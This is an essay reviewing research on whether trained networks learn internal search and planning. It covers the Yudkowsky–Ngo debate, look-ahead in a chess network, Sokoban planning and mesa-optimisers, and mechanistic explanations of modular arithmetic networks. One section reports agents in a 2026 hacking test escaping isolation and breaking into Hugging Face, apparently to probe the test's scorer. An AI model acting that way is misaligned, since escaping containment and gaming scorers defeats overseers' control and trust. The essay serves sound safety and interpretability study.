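Yudkowsky gave Ngo several reasons to expect a capable system to learn search. He asked readers not to present any of them as his main argument, because he had chosen each one to answer a particular question. When Ngo suggested that following rules might come as naturally to a mind as pursuing outcomes, Yudkowsky asked why a book of regulations is so much more unwieldy than a hunter-gatherer. He answered that reality is complicated, so even a simple goal takes complicated behaviour to achieve. If the right action depends on 20 yes-or-no facts, a rulebook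 may need an entry for each of 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million. A searcher needs a goal and a way to predict results, and neither has to get longer when an unfamiliar combination turns up.

Yudkowsky also said it would be very hard to build a system that drives red cars well but is not a few alterations away from driving blue cars well. Even if the system never drove a blue car, training on red cars would find patterns for steering and braking that work for both. He thought theorem proving might be similar. People prove theorems by reusing the reasoning that their ancestors applied to stone hand axes and to each other, so he expected skill at theorems to generalise to tools and to manipulating people more readily than Ngo expected.

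The car example is convincing because we know how driving works, so we know that paint doesn't affect it. Nobody has that kind of knowledge about proving theorems and seizing power. Yudkowsky again replied that people without such knowledge miss what the two abilities have in common.

He also argued that training, like many ways of searching for a solution, is likely to find general patterns first. A difficult problem contains many smaller ones, and patterns that overlap and fit together can be an easier way to solve them all than a separate trick for each. Yudkowsky added that this depends on how strongly training optimises, since gradient descent had already produced many networks that were far from superintelligent. He considered GPT-3 shallow, a mass of memorised patterns interacting with one another, and thought it very unlike what natural selection had built in people.

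### Ngo's reasons for doubt

Ngo accepted that ignorance can make abilities look too separate, but he pointed out that it can also make them look too closely joined, because we tend to lump different human abilities together when we don't know the mechanisms behind them. Yudkowsky agreed. He said that someone who had never heard of eyes, ears or the separate brain areas behind them would be more inclined to assume that any sentient creature must both see and hear.

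People are the main evidence that scientific ability and ambition go together, and Ngo thought our evolutionary history explains why. Our ancestors had to keep their bodies alive in a harsh environment, and they lived in groups that rewarded those who gained power. They also passed on very little knowledge through their genes, so every child had to learn how the world works from scratch, which favoured general learning and general drives. A neural network trained on scientific papers faces none of these pressures. Evolution hardly optimised human brains for science, so Ngo inferred that it should be easier to build an AI as good at science as Einstein than one that good at taking over the world. Yudkowsky broadly agreed, but he expected Ngo to overestimate how far scientific ability could go on its own.

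*Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* draws another contrast with evolution. Chimpanzees had no culture that accumulated across generations, so evolution was not selecting them for the ability to develop technology. That selection became much stronger once human culture began to accumulate. AI systems learn from human culture, including a huge amount of language, from the start of training, so Ngo concluded that later systems will not get a sudden large gain from culture as our ancestors did.

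He also thought that agency comes in degrees, and that training determines how much a system gets. For example, a system trained on experiments lasting a few hours or days might reason very well over that time but lose track of what it was doing after a week, because it was never trained to keep a purpose in mind for longer. Yudkowsky was less confident that such limits would hold. He recalled that Transformer-XL, a language model trained on sequences of about 380 tokens (words or pieces of words), had worked on sequences of about 4,000. Ngo did not find a tenfold increase surprising. Yudkowsky said that after seeing one, he would not be surprised by a hundredfold increase either.

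Ngo's clearest example was an AI trained only to prove theorems, perhaps with one network setting problems for another to solve. He thought it might become far better than any person at this without having goals about the world. He took GPT-3 as some evidence for this view, since it could do a good deal of reasoning with little agency. He would have been significantly less optimistic if language models had been unable to reason until developers trained them to act in complicated environments.

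Yudkowsky conceded that his model of intelligence did not rule out a superhuman theorem prover with little agency. Human mathematicians pursue goals, since they prove one result in order to reach another, but he thought an outer program could supply that direction while a network did the pattern recognition. He also thought such a prover would be a lot easier to build than a safe AI scientist. Science involves hypotheses about the real world, and choosing an experiment that would distinguish between them already means searching over actions and their consequences.

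Ngo then asked about a planner that only writes its plans down, or one that only solves hypothetical problems. Yudkowsky agreed that the second kind was a coherent idea and might be noticeably less dangerous. But if someone gave it the real world as its hypothetical problem, it would become dangerous without any change to its internal workings.

The disagreement is partly about how suddenly search appears. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, read the discussion and agreed that plans with a large effect on the world require consequentialist reasoning. He expected AI systems to develop this reasoning gradually, through heuristics that become less shallow, and thought Yudkowsky expected a sharper change. On Shah's view, a system may for a long time contain some search, over some subjects, mixed with much else.

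### Why the same score can have different causes

Suppose two programs both solve all 1,000 test mazes. A memoriser stores the turns that work for familiar arrangements of walls, while a searcher keeps a map and looks for a route to the exit. If somebody then blocks a corridor, the searcher finds another way round, but the memoriser may walk into the new wall. If somebody moves the exit, the searcher needs one entry on its map changed, and if that entry is wrong, it will navigate just as well to the wrong place.

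A developer who has only the scores cannot tell which program she has, so she cannot predict whether a failure will look like confusion or like competent pursuit of the wrong thing. Ngo and Yudkowsky agreed that the obvious check is to try an example slightly outside the training data and see whether the system fails. As an illustration, Yudkowsky first said he would not be surprised if GPT-4 could work out 27 × 18 but not the area of a 27-by-18-metre rectangle. He then admitted that Codex, OpenAI's program-writing model, had already shown that those two abilities are closely related. The check is also hard to carry out on a model trained on much of the internet, because nobody can be sure which examples are new to it.

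Researchers could instead look for the search itself, but Yudkowsky warned that it might not be in one place. A cat can catch mice in many different rooms, yet much of its skill probably lies in small adjustments throughout its brain, made after past failures and looked up when needed. Someone who inspected its neurons one at a time for consequentialism might find none. Finding search inside a network would therefore support his claim, but failing to find it would be much weaker evidence against it. This asymmetry is reasonable for cats, but it makes the claim harder to refute.

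### Look-ahead in a chess network

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero combines a neural network that proposes moves with a search program, written by people, that explores the positions that could follow. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network alone. It has 109 million weights, processes a position once, and gives every legal move a probability. Without the search program, it reached a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. A network could conceivably play that well by using a vast stock of rules of thumb about the current position, or it could work out what will happen next.

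The team wanted positions where rules of thumb would not be enough. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move, and discarded those that a weaker version of Leela could solve and those that Leela got wrong. This left about 22,500. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, it should use information about h4 when it chooses the knight move.

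They tested this with activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a network into another. First they made a small change to the position, such as removing a piece, which greatly altered Leela's output but hardly affected the weaker network's. Then they ran Leela on the original position and replaced the activations for a single square with those from the altered position. Patching the third move's landing square (h4 in the example) at layer 10 of 15 lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50 per cent to 13. Patching the most influential square in each puzzle, excluding that one, the altered square and the first move's landing square, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

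They also found a component that often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. The network has about 1.5 million similar numbers, and setting a single one in this component to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe could predict the third move's landing square from the activations with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for probes on a network with random weights.

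Together these results are strong evidence that the network considers future moves in difficult tactical positions. They are weaker evidence of search in Yudkowsky's sense, because Jenner's team followed a single line of play and did not test whether the network compares several. The team also picked positions likely to need look-ahead and could not give the exact algorithm the network uses.

Later work showed that knowing about the look-ahead is not enough to predict Leela's moves. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped at each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer chose the winning line but the final output did not. Nearly half of these lines end in checkmate. The look-ahead still operated, and probes could read the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy. But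 87 per cent of the winning lines involved a sacrifice, and in 68 per cent of cases the network played a quiet move instead.

Sandmann's team suspected that the late layers had learned to favour safe play. When they changed the activations so that the network put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles it had been getting wrong. This supports their explanation, but the change was imprecise. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network gained 519 solutions and lost 129. It also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the change must do more than uncover answers that the network had suppressed. The training objective does not seem to have caused the errors, because on the 8,648 positions the objective would have put an average of 93 per cent of the weight on the correct move. Safe play presumably works well in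 the ordinary games the network learned from.

Ngo had asked Yudkowsky why it should be hard to train a strong search process to have blind spots or overriding rules. Leela's network developed a blind spot that nobody intended, but when Sandmann's team restored the engine's search program, the engine found the missing moves once it had searched enough. If other overrides behave like this one, they will weaken as the search around them gets stronger, which would make them poor safety measures.

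A follow-up, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), also used the version of the network that Jenner's team prepared. The causal evidence in all three studies therefore comes from essentially one network, though Sandmann's team also saw forgotten solutions in other Leela networks.

### Planning in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a grid of walls until each sits on a target. The player can't pull, so a single push into a corner may make the puzzle impossible to solve. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game through reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training strengthens those that lead to reward. The network's developers gave it a memory laid out like the board and several rounds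 of computation before each move, but no model of the game's rules and no planning program.

Bush's team defined planning as forming sequences of possible future actions, evaluating them by predicting their consequences, and letting them influence the agent's actions. To look for plans, they trained a probe for each layer. Each probe took the 32 numbers that the layer stores for one square and predicted whether a box would later leave that square, and in which direction. Across the whole board, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When a route ran into an obstacle, the network often replaced it with a longer one that worked. The team also made the agent stand still for five steps at the start, which gave it 15 more rounds of computation, and the plans in its activations improved over those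 rounds.

The strongest test was to change the agent's plan. In 200 specially made levels, a box could reach its target by a short route or a long one, and without intervention the agent chose the short one. The team added the probe's direction for "no box will leave here" to squares on the short route, and the direction for the long route to the box's starting square. Doing this in the third layer made the agent solve the level by the long route 80.6 per cent of the time, compared with 4.1 per cent for random directions of similar size. The same kind of change to the agent's own walking route succeeded in 98.8 per cent of cases, compared with 27.8 per cent for random directions.

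Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in a separately trained network of the same design. Its memory has 96 channels, each a grid with one number per square. The team found that 59 of these channels hold the plan. A high number in a "box right" channel, for example, means a box on that square will go right. When the team erased what the 59 channels had stored from earlier steps, the solve rate fell by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 per cent, and doing it to a random 37 of the plan channels lowered it by 41.3 per cent.

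The network builds a route with weights that copy a high number from each square to the next, forward from a box and backward from a target. Walls contribute negative numbers, which the same weights spread back along the route, erasing its last steps so that another route can grow. If two routes leave a box in different directions, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains. The researchers used this account to extend the network beyond the 10 × 10 boards it had trained on. They multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4, and the network then solved a 40 × 40 level.

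That is a success by the standards of theory-level understanding. The account is short, it guided an intervention on a case far outside training, and the team found the same kinds of weights in four other networks trained from different random starts. The account is incomplete because the team could not interpret 21 of the channels. The four networks also share one design and one game, so we don't know how well the account applies to other designs or games.

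Taufeeque's team also claimed that the network is a mesa-optimiser, a term from 2019 for a trained system that pursues goals through internal reasoning. They argued that the numbers in the plan channels act as a learned measure of value that differs from the training reward, which subtracts 0.1 for every step. The channels contain no such penalty. The network usually takes the shorter route only because that route connects first. Knowing this, the researchers could make it take the longer of two routes.

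One question from 2021 was whether reward alone can produce a search over future actions. The Sokoban results show fairly clearly that it can, at least in a network whose design suits the task. They give little support to the stronger claim that such a search will be general, because this one consists of weights that extend box routes across a grid and cannot represent any other subject. Yudkowsky had told Ngo that a system would be meaningfully less dangerous if it could reason about consequences in only one domain, using machinery separate from the rest of its thinking. Bush's team also found evidence of planning in a simplified Pac-Man game, but said it remains unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

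### Consistent preferences in language models

Search also requires a way to score the results. *Utility Engineering* (2025) looks for one in language models by collecting their stated preferences across many scenarios and testing whether a single utility function fits them. It reports that more capable models have more coherent preferences, as coherence arguments would suggest. This is empirical evidence on a question that Yudkowsky and Ngo had discussed mostly through thought experiments.

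A consistent set of answers is unlikely to arise by chance. If a model compared ten outcomes two at a time and answered at random, its 45 answers would form a consistent ranking only about once in ten million tries. But a model can be consistent without any search. If it has only learned from human writing how good or bad each outcome sounds, and always picks the one that sounds better, its choices will be perfectly consistent even if it never predicts the result of an action. More capable models might become more coherent simply because they learn the human ranking more accurately.

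Stated preferences may also differ from what a model does when it can act. The Sokoban researchers changed a stored plan and saw the agent take another route. In a comparable test, researchers would find the activations that carry a model's ranking of outcomes, alter them, and check whether its plans in unrelated tasks change to match. If only its answers to survey questions changed, the ranking would be a much shallower kind of learned structure than Yudkowsky has in mind.

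### The 2021 claims in 2026

In 2021 Yudkowsky suspected that stacking more layers, as OpenAI had done for GPT-3, would not by itself lead to a GPT-6 that was a true artificial general intelligence. Part of his reason was that nobody could run GPT-3 at a greater search depth, whereas MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, looks further ahead when given more computing time. He expected the first really dangerous system to be able to use more computing time in a similar way, but said he might be wrong.

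OpenAI began to release a model called GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of reasoning in unfamiliar games on which Astra did very well, said in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that it was not claiming the model is an AGI. Developers got this far by keeping the layers and adding reinforcement learning and long written reasoning. Sandmann and colleagues describe the language model in such systems as guiding a search through possible chains of thought, while training on answers that a computer can check builds the successful chains back into the model. Letting a model reason for longer is roughly the kind of dial Yudkowsky described. His doubt about layers alone therefore still stands, but mainly because developers added other methods to the layers. Today's systems resemble GPT-3 more than his remarks would have led one to expect.

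Real AI systems only partly match the theorem prover Ngo imagined. They have become very good at mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, with 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and OpenAI warned that results without such proofs could contain errors. But OpenAI's olympiad model was a general one, whereas Ngo had imagined a mind trained on mathematics and perhaps some science. Developers train general models both to prove theorems and to operate computers, so we can't conclude from a model that does both that the first ability led to the second. A fairer test would train a strong prover on mathematics alone and measure how much more training it needs before it can, say, run a business. Yudkowsky's car comparison implies that it should need surprisingly little.

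Agents have acted in ways that look like pursuing a score. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. In August, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The report said that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack, and that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked rather than to steal the answers.

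Either a search for high-scoring outputs or a large collection of habits rewarded in earlier training would explain this behaviour. METR's judgement about motive is evidence of what the agents did and were apparently trying to achieve, but it does not identify which parts of the network were responsible. Leela's forgotten checkmates show how much a network's output can differ from what it has computed internally. Taufeeque and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it was unresolved whether modern AI agents internally optimise a goal. Answering that would take the kind of intervention that they and Bush's team carried out on Sokoban-playing networks.

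## A network whose algorithm people have worked out

Taufeeque's team explained much of a Sokoban network but could not interpret 21 of its channels. Other researchers have come closer to explaining a whole trained network, on a simpler task called modular addition. It works like adding hours on a clock, where ten o'clock plus five hours is three o'clock. With a modulus of 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112, and one subtracts 113 from any sum of 113 or more.

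### Addition by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to add modulo 113. It reads two numbers and an equals sign, scores each of the 113 possible answers, and outputs the one with the highest score. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. The team used 30 per cent for training and kept the rest as a test.

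The network soon answered every training question correctly but did badly on the rest, as a network that had only memorised its examples would. The team kept training it, and after about 10,000 passes through the training questions, its accuracy on the others climbed to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this late generalisation *grokking*.

The team found that the finished network places the numbers around circles. Its first layer turns an input *a* into the pair

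cos(2π*ka*/113), sin(2π*ka*/113)

The frequency *k* is a whole number. At a frequency of 1, the numbers go once round the circle in order, like the hours on a clock face. At a frequency of 40, each number is 40 places further round than the one before it, so neighbours such as 7 and 8 are far apart.

To add two numbers, the network adds their angles. With *w* short for 2π*k*/113, its middle layers compute two identities from school trigonometry:

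cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

The last layer applies a third identity to compare the resulting angle with the angle of each possible answer *c*. The score for *c* is then a weighted sum, over a handful of frequencies, of

cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

The sum of 100 and 20 is 120, so the right answer modulo 113 is 7. For *c* = 7, *a* + *b* − *c* is 113, which makes the angle a whole number of turns and the cosine 1 at every frequency. At a frequency of 1, the cosine for the wrong answer 8 is about 0.998. A network that used only this frequency would score 7 above 8 by a margin of 0.002, and a tiny error elsewhere could reverse the order. At a frequency of 40, the cosine for 8 drops to about −0.61, but the wrong answer 55 now scores 0.998. Using several frequencies solves the problem, because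 a wrong answer that scores close to 1 at one of them usually scores lower at the others.

The network that Nanda's team studied most closely uses five frequencies. If we count them equally, the scores for 100 + 20 are as follows.

| Frequency | Score for 7 (right) | Score for 8 | Score for 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | 0.96 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.34 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.94 |
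| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.65 |
| Total | 5 | −2.0 | 2.6 |

Of the 112 wrong answers, 23 and 104 come closest to the right one, and they reach only about half its total.

### Testing the account by removal

The cosine formula accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores across all questions and answers. The other 5 per cent could still matter, so Nanda and colleagues tested the effect of removing parts of the scores. The loss rose sharply when they removed any one of the five frequencies. Keeping only those five cut the loss by 70 per cent, so the rest had been slightly harmful noise.

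They ran a similar test one step earlier, on the activations of the 512 neurons in the network's middle layer. According to the account, only ten directions in those activations should matter, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Keeping only those ten halved the loss, while removing only those ten raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by treating all 113 answers as equally likely. When the team replaced 433 of the neurons with short trigonometric formulas, the loss rose by 3 per cent and the accuracy stayed the same.

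The team used the same tools to explain the delay. At each stage of training, they measured how well the network would perform with only its five final frequencies and how well it would perform without them. The network memorised answers for the first 1,400 passes. Between about 1,400 and 9,400, the circular algorithm grew steadily while the test loss hardly moved. Then weight decay, a part of the training procedure that keeps shrinking every weight, removed the memorised answers, and the test loss dropped suddenly at the end of this gradual process. But both measurements depend on the finished network's frequencies, which nobody knows during training, and the team said they had no way to predict when the drop would come.

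### The clock and the pizza

In Nanda's account, the network has to multiply one cosine by another. A transformer can do this with attention, the mechanism that sets how much each position in the input draws on the others. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59 with attention fixed at a constant value, so the networks couldn't use it to multiply. The networks still reached perfect accuracy and placed the numbers on circles, but they used a different algorithm. Zhong's team named Nanda's algorithm the Clock and the new one the Pizza.

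An ordinary clock face shows how the Pizza works. 1 + 5 and 2 + 4 both make 6, and the midpoint of each pair lies on the line from the centre to 3. On a clock, 7 + 11 also makes 6, and its midpoint lies on the same line extended towards 9. Each sum therefore has its own line through the centre, and the network can add two numbers by averaging their positions and finding which line the average is on. The method fails for opposite numbers such as 12 and 6, because their midpoint is the centre, which is on every line.

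In the formula for the scores, this weakness appears as an extra factor:

|cos(π*k*(*a* − *b*)/59)| × cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/59)

The first part is close to zero when the two inputs are nearly opposite on the circle. A network's confidence should therefore depend on the difference between the inputs if it uses the Pizza, but not if it uses the Clock. Zhong and colleagues reduced the constant-attention network to one circle at a time and compared its scores with both formulas. The Pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in the scores, and the Clock formula for about 75 per cent. With one circle, the network answered 33 per cent of questions correctly, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between the inputs. With three circles it reached 91 per cent, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

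The team then varied the attention strength from zero to its normal level. Weak attention produced Pizzas and strong attention produced Clocks. The boundary between them was fairly sharp, and it moved towards stronger attention in wider networks. Some networks seemed to combine the two.

These two algorithms do not cover every case, and networks vary far more than Nanda's alone would suggest. Only about 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy had circular arrangements of numbers, and with two to four layers the share was between 6 and 12 per cent. The team set a strict threshold for what counted as a circle, so some of the others may have fallen just short of it. But in some networks the numbers lay along a line or on looping curves in three dimensions, which the team left for later work.

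### Rival accounts of shuffling

Modular addition is an example of a mathematical group, a set of operations that one can carry out in sequence and undo. The 120 ways of rearranging five cards form another group, and researchers have trained networks on it too. The network receives two rearrangements and has to output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing both in sequence.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed one algorithm for every finite group. Mathematicians can represent each operation by a matrix, a square grid of numbers, in such a way that multiplying two of the matrices gives the matrix for the combined operation. To score an answer *c*, the network multiplies the matrices for the two inputs and for undoing *c*, then adds up the numbers on the diagonal of the result. If *c* is right, the three operations cancel out and the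 total is as large as it can be. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, and the diagonal adds up to

2 cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*n*)

where *n* is the modulus. This is Nanda's formula, apart from a factor of 2, and it now follows from a more general idea. In a network trained on shuffles, two of the available kinds of matrix explained 84.8 per cent of the variation in the scores. Removing the other 15 per cent did not change the loss.

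Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied the same task in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, but concluded that the networks sort the shuffles into *cosets*, equal-sized families of shuffles that share some partial effect. For example, the 120 shuffles can be sorted into five families of 24 according to which card ends up on top. The top card after two shuffles depends only on which position the second shuffle brings to the top and which card the first shuffle put in that position. Enough partial facts like this determine the combined shuffle.

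Each team had evidence from inside the networks and believed it had explained them. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, trained networks in the same way and found structure that both teams had missed. The network learns a small set of points, and its matrices only rearrange those points. In the main example there are five points, evenly spaced on a sphere in four dimensions, and each matrix rearranges them just as its shuffle rearranges the cards. So the network does use matrices, as Chughtai's team thought, but these matrices also contain the information about families of shuffles that Stander's team had found.

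This history should make us cautious about the evidence for any single account. Chughtai's team, like Nanda's before it, fitted a formula, removed what the formula didn't capture, and found that the network performed no worse. Those checks showed that the matrices mattered, but they did not reveal that the description was incomplete.

### The length of a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, suggest a stricter check. An explanation of a network should help someone prove how accurate the network is, and a better explanation allows a shorter proof. Anyone can prove a network's accuracy without understanding it by running it on every input, but no proof needs to be longer than that. Shortening the proof requires knowing which inputs the network treats alike. The proof also can't assume that the explanation is correct.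 Wherever the weights differ from what the explanation predicts, the proof has to assume that the difference lowers accuracy as much as possible.

Gross's team tried this on small transformers that read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. They explain that attention gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number one smaller, so the largest dominates and the network copies it to the output. Running a network on all 16.8 million inputs takes roughly 140 trillion arithmetic operations and gives an average accuracy of 99.92 per cent. A proof that used part of the explanation needed about 34 million operations and guaranteed at least 95 per cent. Another proof used more of the explanation and needed about 2 million operations, but guaranteed at least 70 per cent. The averages cover 151 networks trained from different random starts.

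The guarantee is weaker because those networks' weights contain many small, unexplained irregularities, not because the networks were wrong 30 per cent of the time. The irregularities mostly do no harm in practice, but the proof has to add up the largest error each could cause. That total grows quickly as the irregularities pass from one component to the next. Gross and colleagues consider this a key obstacle to using the method, and it would presumably be far worse in a network with billions of weights.

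A successful short proof is therefore strong evidence for an explanation, but a failed one is harder to interpret. Wu and colleagues turned their account of shuffling into a proof that runs three times faster than trying all 14,400 pairs. It guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks they trained. They could not get any useful guarantee from the two earlier accounts alone. The time saved is trivial, since a computer can check every pair almost instantly, but the result gives an objective reason to prefer one explanation over the others. For the other 55 per cent of the networks, either the explanation is incomplete or the proof's worst-case assumptions are too pessimistic.

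The emphasis on length also exposed a gap in the work on modular addition. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Nanda's team showed what the middle layer of neurons produces but not how. It adds that Zhong's team described that layer in a Pizza network by listing its output for every pair of inputs, which compresses nothing. The paper explains the layer as a form of numerical integration, which estimates the area under a curve by adding up thin strips. The neurons provide the strips.

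### One algorithm or several

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two ways of carrying out one algorithm based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem lets us split a problem about a large modulus into problems about its factors. For example, since 91 is 7 × 13, we can add modulo 91 by adding modulo 7 and modulo 13 separately. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the answer is 10, the only number from 0 to 90 that fits both.

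A prime modulus such as 113 has no factors to use, but the networks do something similar. Each neuron is active for a stretch of neighbouring numbers on its circle, which narrows the answer to an approximate family instead of an exact one. Circles with other frequencies put different numbers next to each other, so each added circle leaves fewer numbers common to all the families, until the right answer clearly stands out.

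This account predicts how many frequencies a network needs. The team proved that if the frequencies are chosen at random, the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, at a modulus of 113, four frequencies are enough to give at least an even chance that the right answer beats every wrong one by a tenth of the maximum score. At a modulus a hundred times larger, eight are enough. When McCracken and colleagues counted the frequencies in trained networks of three designs, a logarithmic curve fitted the counts very well.

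The prediction does not apply to the simplest networks, which have one hidden layer and no learned arrangement of the inputs. These networks use every available frequency, which would be 56 for a modulus of 113. Adding a layer or a learned arrangement reduces the number of frequencies used, and the team does not know why.

McCracken's team also suggests that approximate families will explain networks trained on any group. This suggestion rests partly on Stander's account of shuffling, which they treat as refuting Chughtai's. Wu's team thinks both accounts are partly right. McCracken's team tested only the simplest groups, and they acknowledge that the many groups between addition and shuffling remain unexplored.

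A description that treats the Clock and the Pizza as one algorithm covers more networks, but it no longer implies that a Pizza network will do poorly on opposite numbers. An engineer who wanted to know where a particular network might fail would still need the details of its algorithm.

Researchers have since found similar structure in a very different kind of network. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) examines an image generator that receives pictures of two numbers and has to produce a picture of their sum. The generator also groks, and in the simplest setting, with one picture for each number, it too turns its inputs into repeating waves and combines them using the trigonometric identities.

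### Smaller networks that are harder to explain

Nanda's network has roughly 226,000 weights, and researchers have struggled with networks a tiny fraction of that size. In 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of explaining neural networks, published *AlgZoo*, a collection of such networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights. One family reads a list of numbers one at a time and has to report the position of the second largest.

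The smallest network ARC discusses has 10 weights and handles lists of two. ARC's researchers worked out that its boundary between the two answers lies slightly off the correct line. They calculated from the weights alone that it should make about one mistake in 13,000, which closely matches the measured rate. They think they more or less understand a network with 32 weights that handles lists of three. They could not fully explain the next one they worked on seriously, which has 432 weights, handles lists of ten and is right 95.3 per cent of the time.

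The researchers partly explained how the network's 16 neurons work. One keeps track of the largest number so far, excluding the latest. Others hold the largest number with one particular entry left out, which is useful because leaving out an entry lowers the maximum only if that entry was the largest. But most of the remaining 11 neurons are too densely connected to separate in this way. The researchers used the idea to design a 22-neuron network by hand, and it was right 99 per cent of the time. Even so, they could not match most of the trained network's neurons to those in their design. They had built a better network without understanding the original, whereas a hand-built copy of InceptionV1's curve detector was good evidence that people had understood that detector.

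By ARC's standard, an explanation of a network should let someone estimate the network's accuracy from its weights at least as precisely as they could by running it on random inputs with the same amount of computing. For a full explanation, ARC also adds up the surprising coincidences the explanation relies on, measured in bits, and compares the total with the amount of selection that training applied. For the 10-weight network, the total is about 40 bits, which ARC considers plausible. For the 432-weight network, ARC would regard achieving even the easier goal of matching random sampling as a major breakthrough.

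Modular addition was probably easier to explain because of its symmetry. Every number has the same role on the circle, so one formula covers thousands of questions. Finding the second-largest number has no such regularity, and a network can do it with a patchwork of approximations. Language models can easily do the tasks in *AlgZoo*, so ARC argues that anyone who hopes to understand those models completely should first be able to explain the *AlgZoo* networks.

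ARC plans to develop algorithms that automatically turn weights into estimates, and says "interpretability" may be the wrong word for this. If the plan succeeds, people could have reliable predictions about a network without a theory of it that anyone can understand.

### The mathematics people already had

In *Automation Without Understanding*, an essay defending US funding for mathematics, Park (2026) argues that the researchers could decode Nanda's network only because they recognised Fourier analysis, the mathematics of breaking a pattern into waves. A network that used mathematics nobody had yet invented might look like noise, a lesson he thinks people usually miss.

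Networks grok modular multiplication as they grok modular addition, but earlier studies found waves of every frequency in them and concluded that the algorithm was different and less interpretable. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), those studies had used the wrong kind of Fourier analysis. Modulo 7, for example, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, which covers every number except 0. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add their positions in this list, second and third, and look up the fifth number. That number is 5, which is also the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. Listing the numbers in this order therefore turns multiplication into addition. When the paper's researchers analysed the network using this order, only a few frequencies remained and the neurons fell into neat groups.

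The example supports Park, but it also shows that having the right mathematics is not enough. People have known for centuries that powers turn multiplication into addition, and Chughtai's general account already implied that the idea should work here, but it took several years for anyone to apply it.

Park's point is weaker if it means that people can recognise only algorithms they already know. Zhong's team had no earlier description of the Pizza algorithm, and Chughtai's team knew of none for the matrix algorithm. Both teams put together something new from familiar parts. Familiar parts were not enough for ARC. The second-largest number in a list is a familiar concept, and the running maxima that ARC found are elementary, but dozens of approximations interact, and no known mathematics summarises them.

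### The four tests

The explanation of the modular addition network is very short. Five frequencies, the weight given to each and a few trigonometric identities can replace the network's roughly 226,000 parameters, at least for predicting its scores. An explanation of how every neuron contributes is longer.

Prediction is harder to judge, because a computer can try all 12,769 questions, leaving no new ones to test the theory on. The theory's predictions about other networks are more informative. It gave roughly the right number of frequencies across a wide range of moduli, and researchers could have used it to work out how to look at multiplication. It does not predict which frequencies a particular network will use or when that network will grok.

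The account is unusually good at ruling out possible behaviors. In the Clock formula, the scores depend only on *a* + *b* − *c*, so a network that followed it exactly could not make an isolated mistake, such as getting 60 + 60 wrong but 100 + 20 right. The Pizza formula allows isolated mistakes and shows which pairs of numbers are most likely to produce them. Real networks follow the formulas only approximately, so a guarantee about their behavior also requires a proof.

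How well the account carries over to other networks depends on the level of detail. Chughtai and colleagues distinguish a strong claim, that similar training always produces the same circuits, from a weak one, that the circuits share underlying principles but vary from network to network. Their evidence favours the weak claim. Networks that differed only in their random starting weights learned different sets of matrices, in different numbers and in a different order. Someone who has analysed one of these networks will know what to look for in the next, but will still have to analyse it to find out which frequencies it uses, and whether it is a Clock, a Pizza or one of the arrangements Zhong's team left unexplained.

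## Networks that predict a domain without the human theory of it

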